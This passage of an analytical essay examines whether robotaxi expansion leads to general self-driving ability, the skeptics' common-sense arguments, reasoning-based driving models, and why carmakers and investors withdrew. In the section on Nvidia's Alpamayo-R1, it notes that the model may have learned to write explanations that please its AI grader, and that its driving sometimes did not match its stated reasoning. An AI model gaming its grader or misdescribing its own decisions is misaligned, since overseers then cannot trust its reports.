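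Adding areas leads to general autonomy only if the cost of each new area falls faster than the income it can bring in, and eventually gets close to zero. Waymo would then have a car that needs no local preparation, which is what Tesla and Wayve say they are building. The two approaches would end with the same product but would have removed the driver at different times.

Only some of the cost matters for this question. Waymo needs depots, chargers, cleaners and agreements with airports in every city, but these are costs of running a taxi company, and a privately owned car would need none of them. For general autonomy, only the work of preparing and checking the driving has to disappear. Rural taxi service might never be profitable, even if the cars could drive well on rural roads.

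Collecting map data is probably not the main obstacle. The United States has about 4.2 million miles of public road, and driving all of it three times in each direction would take about 25 million miles. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Keeping the maps current would be a continuing expense, but cars using the roads can report many changes.

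Checking that the car is safe is harder on roads unlike those it already drives. Waymo can apply evidence from Dallas to Houston because the two cities are alike, but it has much less reason to trust that evidence on an unlit mountain road with no lane markings. If every new kind of road needs its own long test, the cost of expanding will stop falling once Waymo runs out of big American cities.

Weather is a similar problem, because a service that can't drive in heavy snow has to stop wherever it falls, however many areas it has opened. Denver is central to Waymo's push into colder climates, according to Quartz, and the company prepared its software for winter with training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. The Ojai, which it introduced in Denver, has heaters to keep ice off the sensors. Denver opened to the public in September, so this is its first winter with passengers.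 If the cars keep running through it, and Waymo then needs little extra work to open other snowy cities, that would be better evidence of general autonomy than another five launches in Texas and Florida.

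## The case that driving everywhere needs an understanding these systems lack

Some skeptics doubt that more data or more service areas will ever produce a car that can drive anywhere. They think good drivers rely on an understanding of the world, and of other people, that driving software doesn't have. Cognitive scientists, roboticists and safety engineers have all argued versions of this, though they expect different failures. Most of them accept that robotaxis can work in set areas.

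### A police officer at a red light

Suppose the light is red and a police officer in the intersection waves a car through. A human driver decides what to do in a second or two, but the decision takes several judgments. She has to notice the gesture and work out that the officer means her and not the van in the next lane. She also has to know that an officer overrules a traffic light, and that she must still wait for the pedestrian who is crossing.

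She must also decide whether the person has any authority. Brooks points out in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that a car should obey police officers, whatever weather gear they are wearing, as well as school crossing guards and road workers, but not a teenager playing a prank. An officer may send a car onto the sidewalk to get around an obstacle, but if a delivery driver blocking the road suggests the same thing, the car should probably refuse.

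A network can learn how to respond to an officer directing traffic if its recordings include enough examples. Unusual cases are harder, such as an off-duty nurse directing traffic around a crash with a flashlight. A human driver can handle that because they understand why someone would stand in the road and wave. Skeptics say the network has only learned which sights usually go with which actions.

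Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes this weakness as shortcut learning, in which a system learns statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason. If nearly every officer in the training clips wore a yellow vest, for example, the network might be responding to the vest. It would do well on test clips from the same streets, but it would mistake a cyclist in a yellow vest waving to a friend for an officer directing traffic.

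Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks common sense would require the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causality, objects and other people. A machine would also need to form abstract concepts and draw analogies from experience. In 2021 she wrote that nobody knew how to give machines these abilities. She also wrote that engineers keep underestimating the problem because people are barely aware of how they do things like walk down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. Such tasks seem easy to people, while chess and mathematics seem hard. For computers the reverse has mostly been true, so a program's success at mathematics is little evidence that it can interpret a police officer's wave.

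Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, applied the argument to cars in a 2016 interview. He said that a person with little experience of parades can still see a crowd filling the street and decide to stop, but a car might not recognize the crowd because it doesn't fit what the software has learned about individuals. He repeated the point in August 2023 in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, days after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco. He conceded that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but said that no amount of training data would stop new situations from turning up.

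If this argument is right, the cars will do well in familiar scenes and keep making strange mistakes in unfamiliar ones. The argument is against general autonomy, and Marcus had already called the cars "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he expected driverless cars to remain in a modest number of cities, "mainly in the West, mainly in good weather." In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct. The one about cars mostly held up, though "mainly in the West" is doubtful if he meant Western countries, because Baidu has a large driverless service in China.

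In 2023, Marcus wrote that truly self-driving cars did not exist yet because every one had a human on board or watching remotely. His tone has changed a lot since then. His forecast for 2029, quoted on the prediction-market page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, is that driverless taxi rides will be common but available in less than half of the world's cities of over 100,000 people. But there are thousands of cities that size, so the forecast could easily come true even if he is wrong about edge cases.

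One weakness of the argument is that "common sense" is vague. According to *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), AI does lack it, but the people calling for it don't explain clearly what having it would mean. If skeptics attribute every mistake to a lack of common sense and every success to mere pattern matching, no fleet's driving record could prove them wrong.

### The car in the floodwater

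The skeptics' best recent example comes from San Antonio, where a Waymo car stopped at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, then tried to drive slowly through the water instead of turning around. The car was recovered downstream four days later, according to Highways News' *Self-driving cars lack common sense, says Autobrains CEO*. Waymo said in its recall notice that the software might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The software had apparently detected a problem, since the car stopped, but it still made the wrong choice.

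In 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles over the flooding problem, and a similar number because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Igal Raichelgauz, who runs Autobrains, a company selling driving software that it presents as a remedy, argued in CTech that both faults come from a lack of common sense. He said an experienced driver "instinctively understands" that standing water may hide a washed-out road.

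Many experienced drivers evidently don't understand this. More than half of flood drownings in the United States happen when somebody drives into the water. The San Antonio failure is therefore weaker evidence of a failing peculiar to machines than it first appears. The construction-zone recall is better evidence, because few sober drivers go past a barrier onto a closed freeway.

### Driving as negotiation

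Brooks's main objection concerns other people. His *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, from January 2017, describes how people cross the street near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the longer streets, a pedestrian may step partly off the curb, expecting the second car to stop but not the first. People look at the driver's face before walking in front of a car. At the busy crossings in Central Square, pedestrians who notice a patient driver will hold back, wave the car through, and expect the driver to go.

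Even using the horn requires some social judgment. If a car is blocking a narrow street because its driver is texting, a gentle toot usually works. The same toot is rude if the driver is helping a frail person out of the car. Honking at a delivery truck is useless, but Brooks says it can shame a plumber into moving. In his neighborhood, a driver who can't tell these situations apart will either wait a long time or anger people.

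Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* quotes Barry Brown, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who likewise calls driving "a complex social activity." A car that follows the law precisely can still break a local custom. A Waymo passenger wrote in Lawfare that the car stopped completely at every stop sign, which he said human drivers almost never do.

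In February 2016 a Google car in Mountain View, California, pulled out in front of a bus that its software had predicted would yield, and the two collided. In Slate (2016), a vision scientist argued that software tweaks might not be enough to fix such errors, because the car had not inferred what the bus driver was thinking. But Google's test driver, who had been watching the bus in the mirror, also wrongly assumed it would yield, which makes the example less convincing.

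Brooks's argument counts more directly against driverless service in set areas than Marcus's does. In 2017 Brooks thought that engineers would soon build reasonable Level 4 systems, but that public anger would keep them out of most places where cars and pedestrians mix. Cautious cars would get stuck at crossings, perhaps for hours in Central Square, and infuriate the drivers behind them. People would also bully the cars by pretending to step off the curb. He expected driverless ride-hailing only in areas where people already obey walk signals.

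That forecast looks too pessimistic. Waymo runs one of its largest services in San Francisco, where its cars deal with crowds, double-parked trucks and jaywalkers every day. Local customs also seem easier to learn than Brooks suggested, since Wayve's software, trained in Britain, needed so little American driving data. But Waymo has not opened in Cambridge, and some of the anger Brooks predicted has appeared. He reports that Waymo's cars caused hours-long traffic jams in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, and residents of an east London street have complained about its vehicles there.

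Brooks has since revised his view of the business, and by January 2026 he thought Waymo had "a shot at succeeding." He has not changed his mind about negotiation, and cites an incident from November 2025. A FedEx truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside his house on a steep San Francisco street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up. It tried again, and he forced it back twice more before it turned around, which he thinks a remote worker told it to do. He argues that any human driver would have understood that the truck was never going to back down the hill, and turned around.

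In mid-2026 Brooks noted that bystanders still cannot communicate with the cars. This part of his objection is the hardest to answer with more training data. A network can learn to recognize a pedestrian's wave, but the pedestrian also looks for a nod in return, and the car has no driver to give one. Lights or a display on the car could replace some of a driver's signals if people learn to read them.

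### Failures that an average hides

Safety engineers can set aside what the software understands. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in 2023 that the failures of AI systems are hard to predict. In an interview with The Deep View, she described a self-driving car, in admittedly oversimplified terms, as a perception component and a planning component. Planning depends on perception, so a car with a flawless planner can still hit something that its perception component has missed or misjudged.

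A crash in San Francisco in March 2023 shows how odd and hard to foresee such failures can be. A driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's software was predicting the bus's movement from the front section, which the car could no longer see, although the rear section was braking directly ahead.

Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that their safety is "won or lost" on edge cases. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights. A person would recognize a child, but the scene may be an unfamiliar pattern of colors to a trained network, and the engineers may not find out until a car encounters such a scene on the road.

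An average crash rate can hide a failure like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles of ordinary driving, and also crashes in one of every ten floods it meets. In a dry city where it meets 10 floods over that distance, it has 11 crashes, and the flood problem barely affects the total. In a wetter city with 200 floods, the same car has 30 crashes. Its record in the dry city is a poor guide to its safety in the wetter one.

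Koopman also wrote, in reply to a reader, that society will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident rather than on average, even though this is not "optimal on a purely utilitarian basis." He expects people to ask whether a careful driver would have done what the car did, and not to excuse a car that endangers schoolchildren because the overall crash rate is low. He also thinks it will be years before anyone knows how the overall statistics turn out at scale.

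This argument applies fully to services in set areas. After a Waymo struck a child in early 2026, Koopman warned in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the company's first clearly at-fault death could threaten its existence and perhaps the whole industry's. Cruise is a precedent. It stopped operating in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, who survived, though the company made things worse by not being open about what happened.

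Koopman does not think the problem is hopeless. He calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of edge cases, provided companies get serious about how well it works. But the growth of the fleets has not reassured him. In 2026 the newsletter he writes with Junko Yoshida, Phil & Junko on AV Safety's *Weekly News*, said that the rapid expansion makes safety feel like "a solved problem," under a headline saying that quick fixes aren't working. Waymo's trouble with flooding gives his concern some support. Forbes described the company's cars getting stuck in a Phoenix flood in September 2025, and Waymo was still recalling cars over flooding the next year.

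### What the cars already handle

Several of the skeptics' old examples no longer support their case well. In 2019 Waymo published a video of one of its cars following a police officer's hand signals at an intersection in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had failed. During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which the software is designed to treat as four-way stops.

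The same power cut also supports the skeptics' case. At dark traffic signals, the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The software could often choose the right action, but its confidence was too low to act without confirmation. Police scenes can also cause trouble. NBC News has reported that a driverless Waymo inadvertently took its riders into a tense police stop.

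The common-sense argument is hard to use as a forecast because nobody seems able to say in advance which scenes require understanding and which a well-trained network can manage without it. Marcus and Mitchell may be right that the network lacks any understanding of what an officer is, but passengers mainly care how often that affects the car's driving.

Developers also dispute the diagnosis. Waymo (2026) holds that large enough models can develop complex reasoning when the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. Mitchell would agree that such priors are brittle, as she recounts how the expert systems of the 1980s failed because the people writing their rules left out knowledge they didn't realize they had. In 2021 she described an open debate over whether more data and bigger networks would be enough or something more fundamental was missing.

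### Models that write out their reasoning

The newest attempt to supply the missing reasoning is the vision-language-action model. Engineers start with a model already trained on huge amounts of text and images, then teach it to output a path for the car. This approach directly addresses Marcus's parade example. Driving clips may include very few parades, but the data for a model trained on much of the internet includes plenty of material about what parades are and how people behave at them.

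Waymo's EMMA, built on Google's Gemini model, can write a short description of the important objects and what they are likely to do before it proposes a path. *Alpamayo-R1*, from the chipmaker Nvidia, does something similar. Its training data include explanations, drafted by software with human help, that link each driving decision to its cause. For our red light, one might read "proceed, because the officer is waving us through." A second component then turns the decision into a path the car can physically follow. During training, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good explanations and for driving consistently with them.

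| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA (2024) | Compare planned paths with recorded human driving, with and without written reasoning | 6.7% better with reasoning |
| Alpamayo-R1 (2025) | Compare planning on difficult cases with a version that outputs only a path | Up to 12% more accurate |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Another AI model grades the explanations before and after reinforcement learning | 45% better |
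| Alpamayo-R1 | Check whether the path matches the explanation, before and after reinforcement learning | 37% more consistent |
| Alpamayo, 10-billion-parameter version (2026) | Corrupt the sensor data in eight ways across 1,996 scenarios | Path errors jump when the explanation changes |

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also reports steady improvement as the model grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, which supports those who expect scale to help. But the driving gains are modest, and because they are all relative, they don't show how often the car would still make mistakes. Matching a recorded human path is also an imperfect test, because there may be several good ways through an intersection.

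The 45% improvement in the explanations is the least convincing result. A large AI model graded them, and the training had also used feedback from such a model as its reward, so Alpamayo may partly have learned to write explanations that such a model scores highly. The improvement in consistency shows that before this training Alpamayo sometimes drove in a way that didn't fit its explanation.

Mitchell's paper quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers were misleading themselves by naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL." He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that it understood something. His warning applies to Nvidia's set of explanations, which the company calls the "Chain of Causation" dataset. A better test of causal understanding would be to remove every example of police directing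 traffic from the driving data and see what the model does when it meets an officer.

*Why self-driving AI fails when cameras fog up* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a stress test, comes closest to examining how these models fail. It found a correlation of 0.99 between how well a model's explanation held up under corrupted sensor data and how well its path did. A car might therefore use a change in its explanation as a warning that it is about to make a mistake.

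But the researchers could compare each corrupted scene with a clean version, which a car in real fog doesn't have. The car would need a substitute, such as checking whether its explanation stays the same from one moment to the next. The correlation also doesn't show that the explanation controls the driving, because fog on the camera could impair each independently. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard engineering at Waymo, told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much."

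## Why carmakers and investors withdrew, and what that says about their expectations

Most of the companies that gave up their self-driving projects between 2020 and 2024 said that the technology would probably come, but too late and at too high a cost for them to fund, and that they could buy it from another company when it did. They did not share Marcus's doubts about what the software could ever learn. "Profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off," Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in October 2022, adding that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself.

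A company can take this view and still expect robotaxis in every city eventually. A carmaker or ride-hailing company could buy its driving software, just as airlines fly planes they don't build.

### Uber and Lyft

Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, before funding peaked. The unit employed about 1,200 people and spent roughly $500 million a year. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that the unit was going to run out of money by the end of 2021, the year Uber had promised to make a profit. SoftBank, Benchmark and other investors had been privately urging Uber to reconsider the project because it was taking so long and costing so much. The unit's other troubles included a lawsuit from Waymo and a test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

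Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in cash in return for 26% of the enlarged company, although people usually call the deal a sale. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, according to Hu, Bellon and Lee (2020), down from $7.25 billion the year before. Aurora also promised to launch its self-driving vehicles on Uber's network. Uber stopped paying for development but kept a large stake in the result, which would have been a strange choice if its managers thought the technology would never work. The stake has been slow to pay off. Aurora's market value was $9.9 billion in September 2025, according to F-Prime, about the same as the $10 billion in the 2020 deal, although Aurora had raised more money in between.

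Lyft followed in April 2021, agreeing to sell its self-driving unit to Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, for $200 million up front and $350 million over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft to sell autonomous-driving unit in $550-million Toyota deal* (2021). Lyft expected to save $100 million a year and to reach an adjusted profit by the third quarter instead of the end of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Lyft is selling its self-driving car unit for $550 million* (2021) reported that analysts who had spoken to Lyft's managers said the company no longer believed it had to develop the technology in-house. Lyft kept its partnerships with Waymo and Motional and still aimed to offer driverless cars through its app in 2023.

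Both units went to companies that wanted to expand their self-driving work. Woven Planet (2021) presented its purchase as a way to speed up development of its own software. These two exits therefore moved engineers from one developer to another, and are better evidence of what a loss-making ride-hailing company could afford than of what the industry expected.

### Argo AI

Argo AI found no such buyer. Ford had committed $1 billion to it in 2017, and by 2022 Ford and Volkswagen each owned about 39%. They closed it in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

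On a call with analysts that day, Farley said Ford still believed in Level 4. But he estimated that companies had put more than $100 billion into it and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale," according to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. He listed advances he thought were still missing, such as cheap, reliable sensors and networks that could learn to drive more safely than people in complex cities. He also described costs that better software would not remove: depots, detailed maps, a large fleet, and human drivers for days when the weather is too bad for the automated cars. John Lawler, the chief financial officer, thought a meaningful business was more than five years away.

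Ford's executives gave differing accounts of whether money was a constraint. Lawler said the company was "not capital constrained", and it had $32 billion in cash. Farley said that Argo's plan had depended on raising money from the stock market, which had become much harder, and that Ford had looked for other partners and funding. These statements can both be true if Ford had enough money to keep funding Argo alone but had never intended to. Doug Field, who ran technology for Ford's electric cars, said the real constraint was the number of excellent engineers.

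Ford hired several hundred people from Argo to work on BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system, which it hoped to bring up to Level 3. Ford could sell such a system much sooner, and to far more customers, than a fully autonomous one. Volkswagen continued developing a driverless van with another supplier, Mobileye.

### Cruise and Apple

Cruise's collapse began with a crash on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling over is one way a Level 4 car is supposed to make itself safe without a person's help, but here it injured her further.

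California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said the company had withheld the footage of the dragging. Cruise grounded its cars nationwide. Its founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company fired nine executives and laid off a quarter of its staff, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

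General Motors said for more than a year that it was committed to Cruise (Fortune, 2024). In June 2024 it provided another $850 million, and Cruise put cars with safety drivers back on the road in Texas and Arizona. On 10 December, GM stopped funding the robotaxis. It had once planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025 (Krisher, 2024, *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*).

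GM (2024) said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work because of the time and resources needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Paul Jacobson, its chief financial officer, said that GM had already invested $10 billion and had talked to outside investors without finding a deal that suited its shareholders, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The exit would save more than $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion GM was spending on Cruise each year. GM could already sell Super Cruise, its hands-free driver assistance, and expected it to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years, Fortune (2025) reported.

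GM's complaint about competition is evidence that it thought robotaxis were feasible, since a company can only fall behind in a market if a competitor has a working product. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion less than two months earlier. GM also said that driver assistance would be its route to "fully autonomous personal vehicles", a harder technical goal than a taxi service in part of one city. GM gave no date for reaching that goal, so the statement committed it to very little.

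Apple's exit is less informative. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that Apple had canceled its car project after about ten years and was moving many of the project's 2,000 staff to generative AI. Apple had never announced the car, so it never had to explain the decision publicly. A month earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Apple had scaled its plans back to driver assistance and postponed the launch to 2028, so when Apple canceled the project, it was giving up on making an electric car more than on autonomy.

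### Carmakers drop Level 3

By 2026, the first carmakers to sell Level 3 automation were giving it up. In 2022 it had seemed a sensible compromise, because owners could look away from the road on a freeway and carmakers would not have to run a taxi company.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first such system in the United States. It worked only in parts of California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, by day and in good weather, and cost $2,500 a year. A commuter who used it for 100 hours a year would have paid $25 an hour to be able to look away from the road. BMW charged €6,000 for a system that worked at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW dropped it from the 2026 version of the 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Stellantis had shelved its own program in 2025.

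S&P Global (2026) concludes that early Level 3 systems worked technically but were not commercially viable. Liability added to the problem, because the manufacturer is responsible for the driving while a Level 3 system is on. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible, so a carmaker can offer driver assistance on many more roads with cheaper equipment.

The consultancy TechInsights disagrees in part, arguing in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. A Level 3 car must get a person who may be watching a film to take over within seconds, which is much easier in a traffic jam than at 80 mph. If that is why the systems were limited to low speeds, unsolved engineering was partly to blame for weak demand. The same could be true of robotaxis. When an executive calls the business too expensive, the reason may be that the cars still need too much equipment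 and help.

Mercedes at first planned to try again, telling WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. By November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that Mercedes would improve Level 2 and then go straight to Level 4, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects Level 4 cars to enter production after 2030. In the meantime, Mercedes is already buying much of the technology it might once have built itself. It is testing S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with Momenta, a Chinese software company, and uses Nvidia's technology for its driver assistance.

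### What a five-year delay does to a project's value

A company can stop funding a project without becoming any less confident that it will work. Suppose a carmaker gives its robotaxi project a 60% chance of success. Success would be worth $20 billion on the day the service is ready, and until then the project costs $1 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but the method is the usual one. The project's value today is

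p × V / (1 + r)^T − C × (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r

Here p is the chance of success, V the payoff, C the yearly cost, T the number of years until the service is ready, and r the discount rate (the yearly return investors demand). The first term is the expected payoff in today's money, and the second is the total of the yearly costs, also in today's money.

If the service takes five years and investors want 8%, the payoff is worth 0.6 × 20 / 1.08⁵, or $8.2 billion. The payments come to $4.0 billion, so the project is worth $4.2 billion. Now suppose the carmaker still thinks it has a 60% chance of success, but the service will take ten years and investors want 12%. The payoff shrinks to $3.9 billion and the payments grow to $5.7 billion, so the project loses $1.8 billion.

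The last column of the table shows what happens if the carmaker spends nothing now and buys the technology later from a supplier that takes 70% of the value.

| Years until ready | Discount rate | Value of building ($ billion) | Value of buying later ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8% | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 12% | −1.8 | 1.2 |

In this example, the delay reduces the project's value much more than the higher rate does, because it adds five years of costs as well as postponing the payoff. Building is the better choice on the original schedule, but the delay makes it better for the carmaker to wait and buy, which is roughly what Farley said Ford might do.

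The weak point in Farley's plan is the supplier's price. If only one company has working software, it can ask for more than 70%, or refuse to sell and run the taxis itself.

The example also shows why outsiders struggle to interpret an exit. If the carmaker had kept the five-year schedule and the 8% rate but cut its estimated chance of success from 60% to 16%, the project's value would have fallen to the same −$1.8 billion.

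### Four explanations for the fall in funding

Investors may have withdrawn because they stopped believing that the cars would work or came to expect them later, because higher interest rates made them less willing to wait, or because the failures were specific to particular companies. The rest of the robotics industry is a useful comparison because it faced the same interest rates. These are F-Prime's figures for the Americas, Europe and Israel, in billions of dollars.

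| What the companies build | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change in 2022 | Change in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.2 | −58% | −46% |
| Robots for a single industry, such as warehouses or medicine | 6.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | +3% | −29% |
| Sensors, drones and components | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | −33% | −25% |

Investors had not turned against robots in general in 2022, and whatever caused the first year of the fall affected vehicles much more. Funding for components also dropped, which would be expected if lidar makers were losing customers, although that category also includes drones. In 2023 funding fell in all three categories, so a general shortage of money explains the second year better than the first.

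But even in 2022, the comparison does not rule out interest rates as a cause. A warehouse robot might pay off in three years and a robotaxi in ten. When the discount rate rises from 8% to 12%, a payoff three years away loses 10% of its value and one ten years away loses 30%. The same rise in rates should therefore reduce the value of vehicle projects about three times as much. That would still not explain the whole difference, since a payoff would have to be about 24 years away to lose 58% of its value from the higher discount rate alone. Funding can fall further than value, though, because investors stop funding a project altogether once it no longer looks profitable.

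The comparison has other limits. Single-industry robots include military ones, for which demand may have risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Waymo raised $2.5 billion in 2021 and nothing in 2022, which accounts for 45% of the drop in vehicle funding. A company that raises money every few years will have years without a round even if nobody's expectations have changed. Without Waymo, vehicle funding fell 43% in 2022, which is still very different from a 3% rise.

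The timing of the exits also counts against interest rates as the main cause. Uber and Lyft left when the Federal Reserve's main rate was near zero, and Ford closed Argo when the rate was just over 3%. Investment returned when the rate was higher still, at close to 5%, with Waymo's $5.6 billion round in October 2024. The involvement of Alphabet, Waymo's parent, weakens this point, since a parent with plenty of cash is less sensitive to interest rates than a venture fund.

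Higher rates did make it harder for investors to get their money out. By F-Prime's count, acquisitions and stock-market listings across robotics came to $10.6 billion in 2021, $4.3 billion in 2022 and $1.5 billion in 2023. This supports what Farley said about Argo being unable to go public. But the decline affected all robotics companies, so on its own it can't explain why self-driving did so much worse than the rest of robotics in 2022.

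Company-specific failure explains GM's withdrawal from Cruise better than it explains the industry's loss of funding. Most of the fall in funding had already happened by the time of Cruise's crash in October 2023. Argo had no comparable scandal, and self-driving companies raised $8.2 billion in 2020 despite Uber's fatal crash in 2018. Cruise's crash did matter to GM, because Cruise lost more than a year while Waymo pulled ahead, and GM then had to decide whether to pay to catch up.

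There is little evidence that companies stopped believing full autonomy was feasible. Executives at Ford and GM denied that they had, though they had obvious reasons not to tell shareholders they had spent billions on something impossible. Companies' actions are better evidence. Uber took shares in Aurora, Lyft kept its partners and Volkswagen found another supplier. Investors who stayed in the sector moved their money to trucks in 2023. A truck that drives between two freeway depots needs much less general ability than a taxi, so it should be ready sooner. Investors who had decided the technology would never work would have had no reason to fund trucks.

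The explanation that fits the most evidence is that carmakers and investors withdrew because they came to expect full autonomy later. Ford's managers gave the delay as a reason, Uber's investors had complained about the time frame, and McKinsey's respondents moved their forecasts back in the same period. Higher interest rates made the delay more expensive. Some investors may also have stopped believing in cars that could drive themselves anywhere, while still believing in robotaxis. Their exits would look much the same, because a company that had valued its project on the assumption that such cars would arrive soon would have had to cut that value sharply.

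### What the new money is betting on

When investment recovered between 2024 and 2026, most of it went to a narrower product than the one people were discussing in 2016. A record year for funding therefore does not necessarily mean that investors again expect cars to drive themselves everywhere.

| Investment | What it pays for first | Does it depend on general autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's $16 billion round and $5 billion loan | More cars and more cities | No |
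| Waabi's round of up to $1 billion | Driverless trucks, and robotaxis on Uber | No |
| Uber's deals with Nuro, Lucid and Rivian | Robotaxis in chosen cities | No |
| Wayve's 2026 round | One driving system for many carmakers, starting with driver assistance | It would gain most, but can earn money without it |
| GM's spending on Super Cruise | Driver assistance | No |
| Tesla's share price | Robotaxis, private cars that drive themselves, and humanoid robots | Probably, or on something close to it |

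Waymo's backers and the managers who closed Argo could both be right. Farley said in 2022 that profitable service at scale was a long way off. Waymo's investors are betting that it is now close enough in large cities to justify the investment. Neither position is much evidence of whether autonomous cars can handle harder conditions, such as an unlit mountain road in winter.

Uber's deals fit the plan to buy the technology later. Keeping its own unit from 2021 through 2026 would have cost about $3 billion, at $500 million a year, with no certainty of producing a working car. The deals come to at most $1.8 billion. Uber is betting that several suppliers will succeed and compete for its passengers. That bet would look much worse if Waymo ended up with most of the market and preferred to use its own app.

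Investors' largest bet on autonomy is Tesla stock. The company earned about $3.8 billion in 2025. At 15 times earnings, a generous multiple for a carmaker, that profit would justify a market value of $57 billion, about 3% of Tesla's actual $1.68 trillion in December 2026. Nearly all the rest depends on future growth, and investors don't say how much of that growth they expect from self-driving, humanoid robots and Tesla's other businesses.

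If half of Tesla's market value, about $800 billion, is for self-driving, and shareholders want a return of 10% a year, that business would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion in five years. At 20 times earnings, it would need a yearly profit of $64 billion. If each robotaxi made $10,000 a year after all costs, Tesla would need 6.4 million of them. Texas had fewer than 2,000 robotaxis on its register in early December.

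A fleet of 6.4 million robotaxis would not fit into service areas like today's. Waymo has about two cars per square mile, and even at ten times that density, the fleet would need roughly 300,000 square miles, about three times all the urban land in the United States. Tesla could reach that number by operating in many countries, running far more cars per square mile in the biggest cities, or selling self-driving to private owners. Selling to private owners comes closest to general autonomy, because people expect their own car to work wherever they go.

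These assumptions are rough, and halving or doubling any of them changes the answer a lot. The price also doesn't mean that shareholders expect this outcome. A 10% chance of an $8 trillion business is worth the same $800 billion, and some shareholders may only expect to sell to someone more optimistic. Investors can therefore pay today's price for Tesla even if they think general autonomy will probably fail. Ford's decision to close Argo is likewise compatible with its managers thinking that Level 4 would probably succeed.

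### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence of what Ford and GM expected would be the forecasts their boards saw before deciding to withdraw. If Ford's 2022 forecast gave the same chance of success as its 2021 forecast but a later date, that would show that Ford withdrew from Argo because of the delay, not because it thought success had become less likely. A lawsuit or a former executive might one day reveal these forecasts.

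Share prices could provide evidence sooner. Aurora and the Chinese robotaxi companies trade publicly, so a researcher could compare how their share prices move after surprise changes in interest rates and after technical news, such as a rival starting service in a snowy city. The researcher could also look at the weeks after the Cruise crash. A fall in the shares of every self-driving company would mean that investors took the crash as news about the technology, while a fall in GM's shares alone would mean that they blamed Cruise.

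Carmakers that withdrew because full autonomy was too far off should return as it gets closer, probably as buyers, and Mercedes has already said roughly when that would be. If suppliers are selling proven Level 4 software at a reasonable price in the early 2030s and carmakers still don't want it, timing was not their main objection. The Level 3 experience suggests they may have doubted whether private buyers would pay enough. All About Industries' *Mercedes-Benz is Working on Fully Autonomous Private Cars* reports that other carmakers had this doubt about highly automated cars while Mercedes was testing Level 4 in Beijing.

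## Whether rare situations can be mastered with more data

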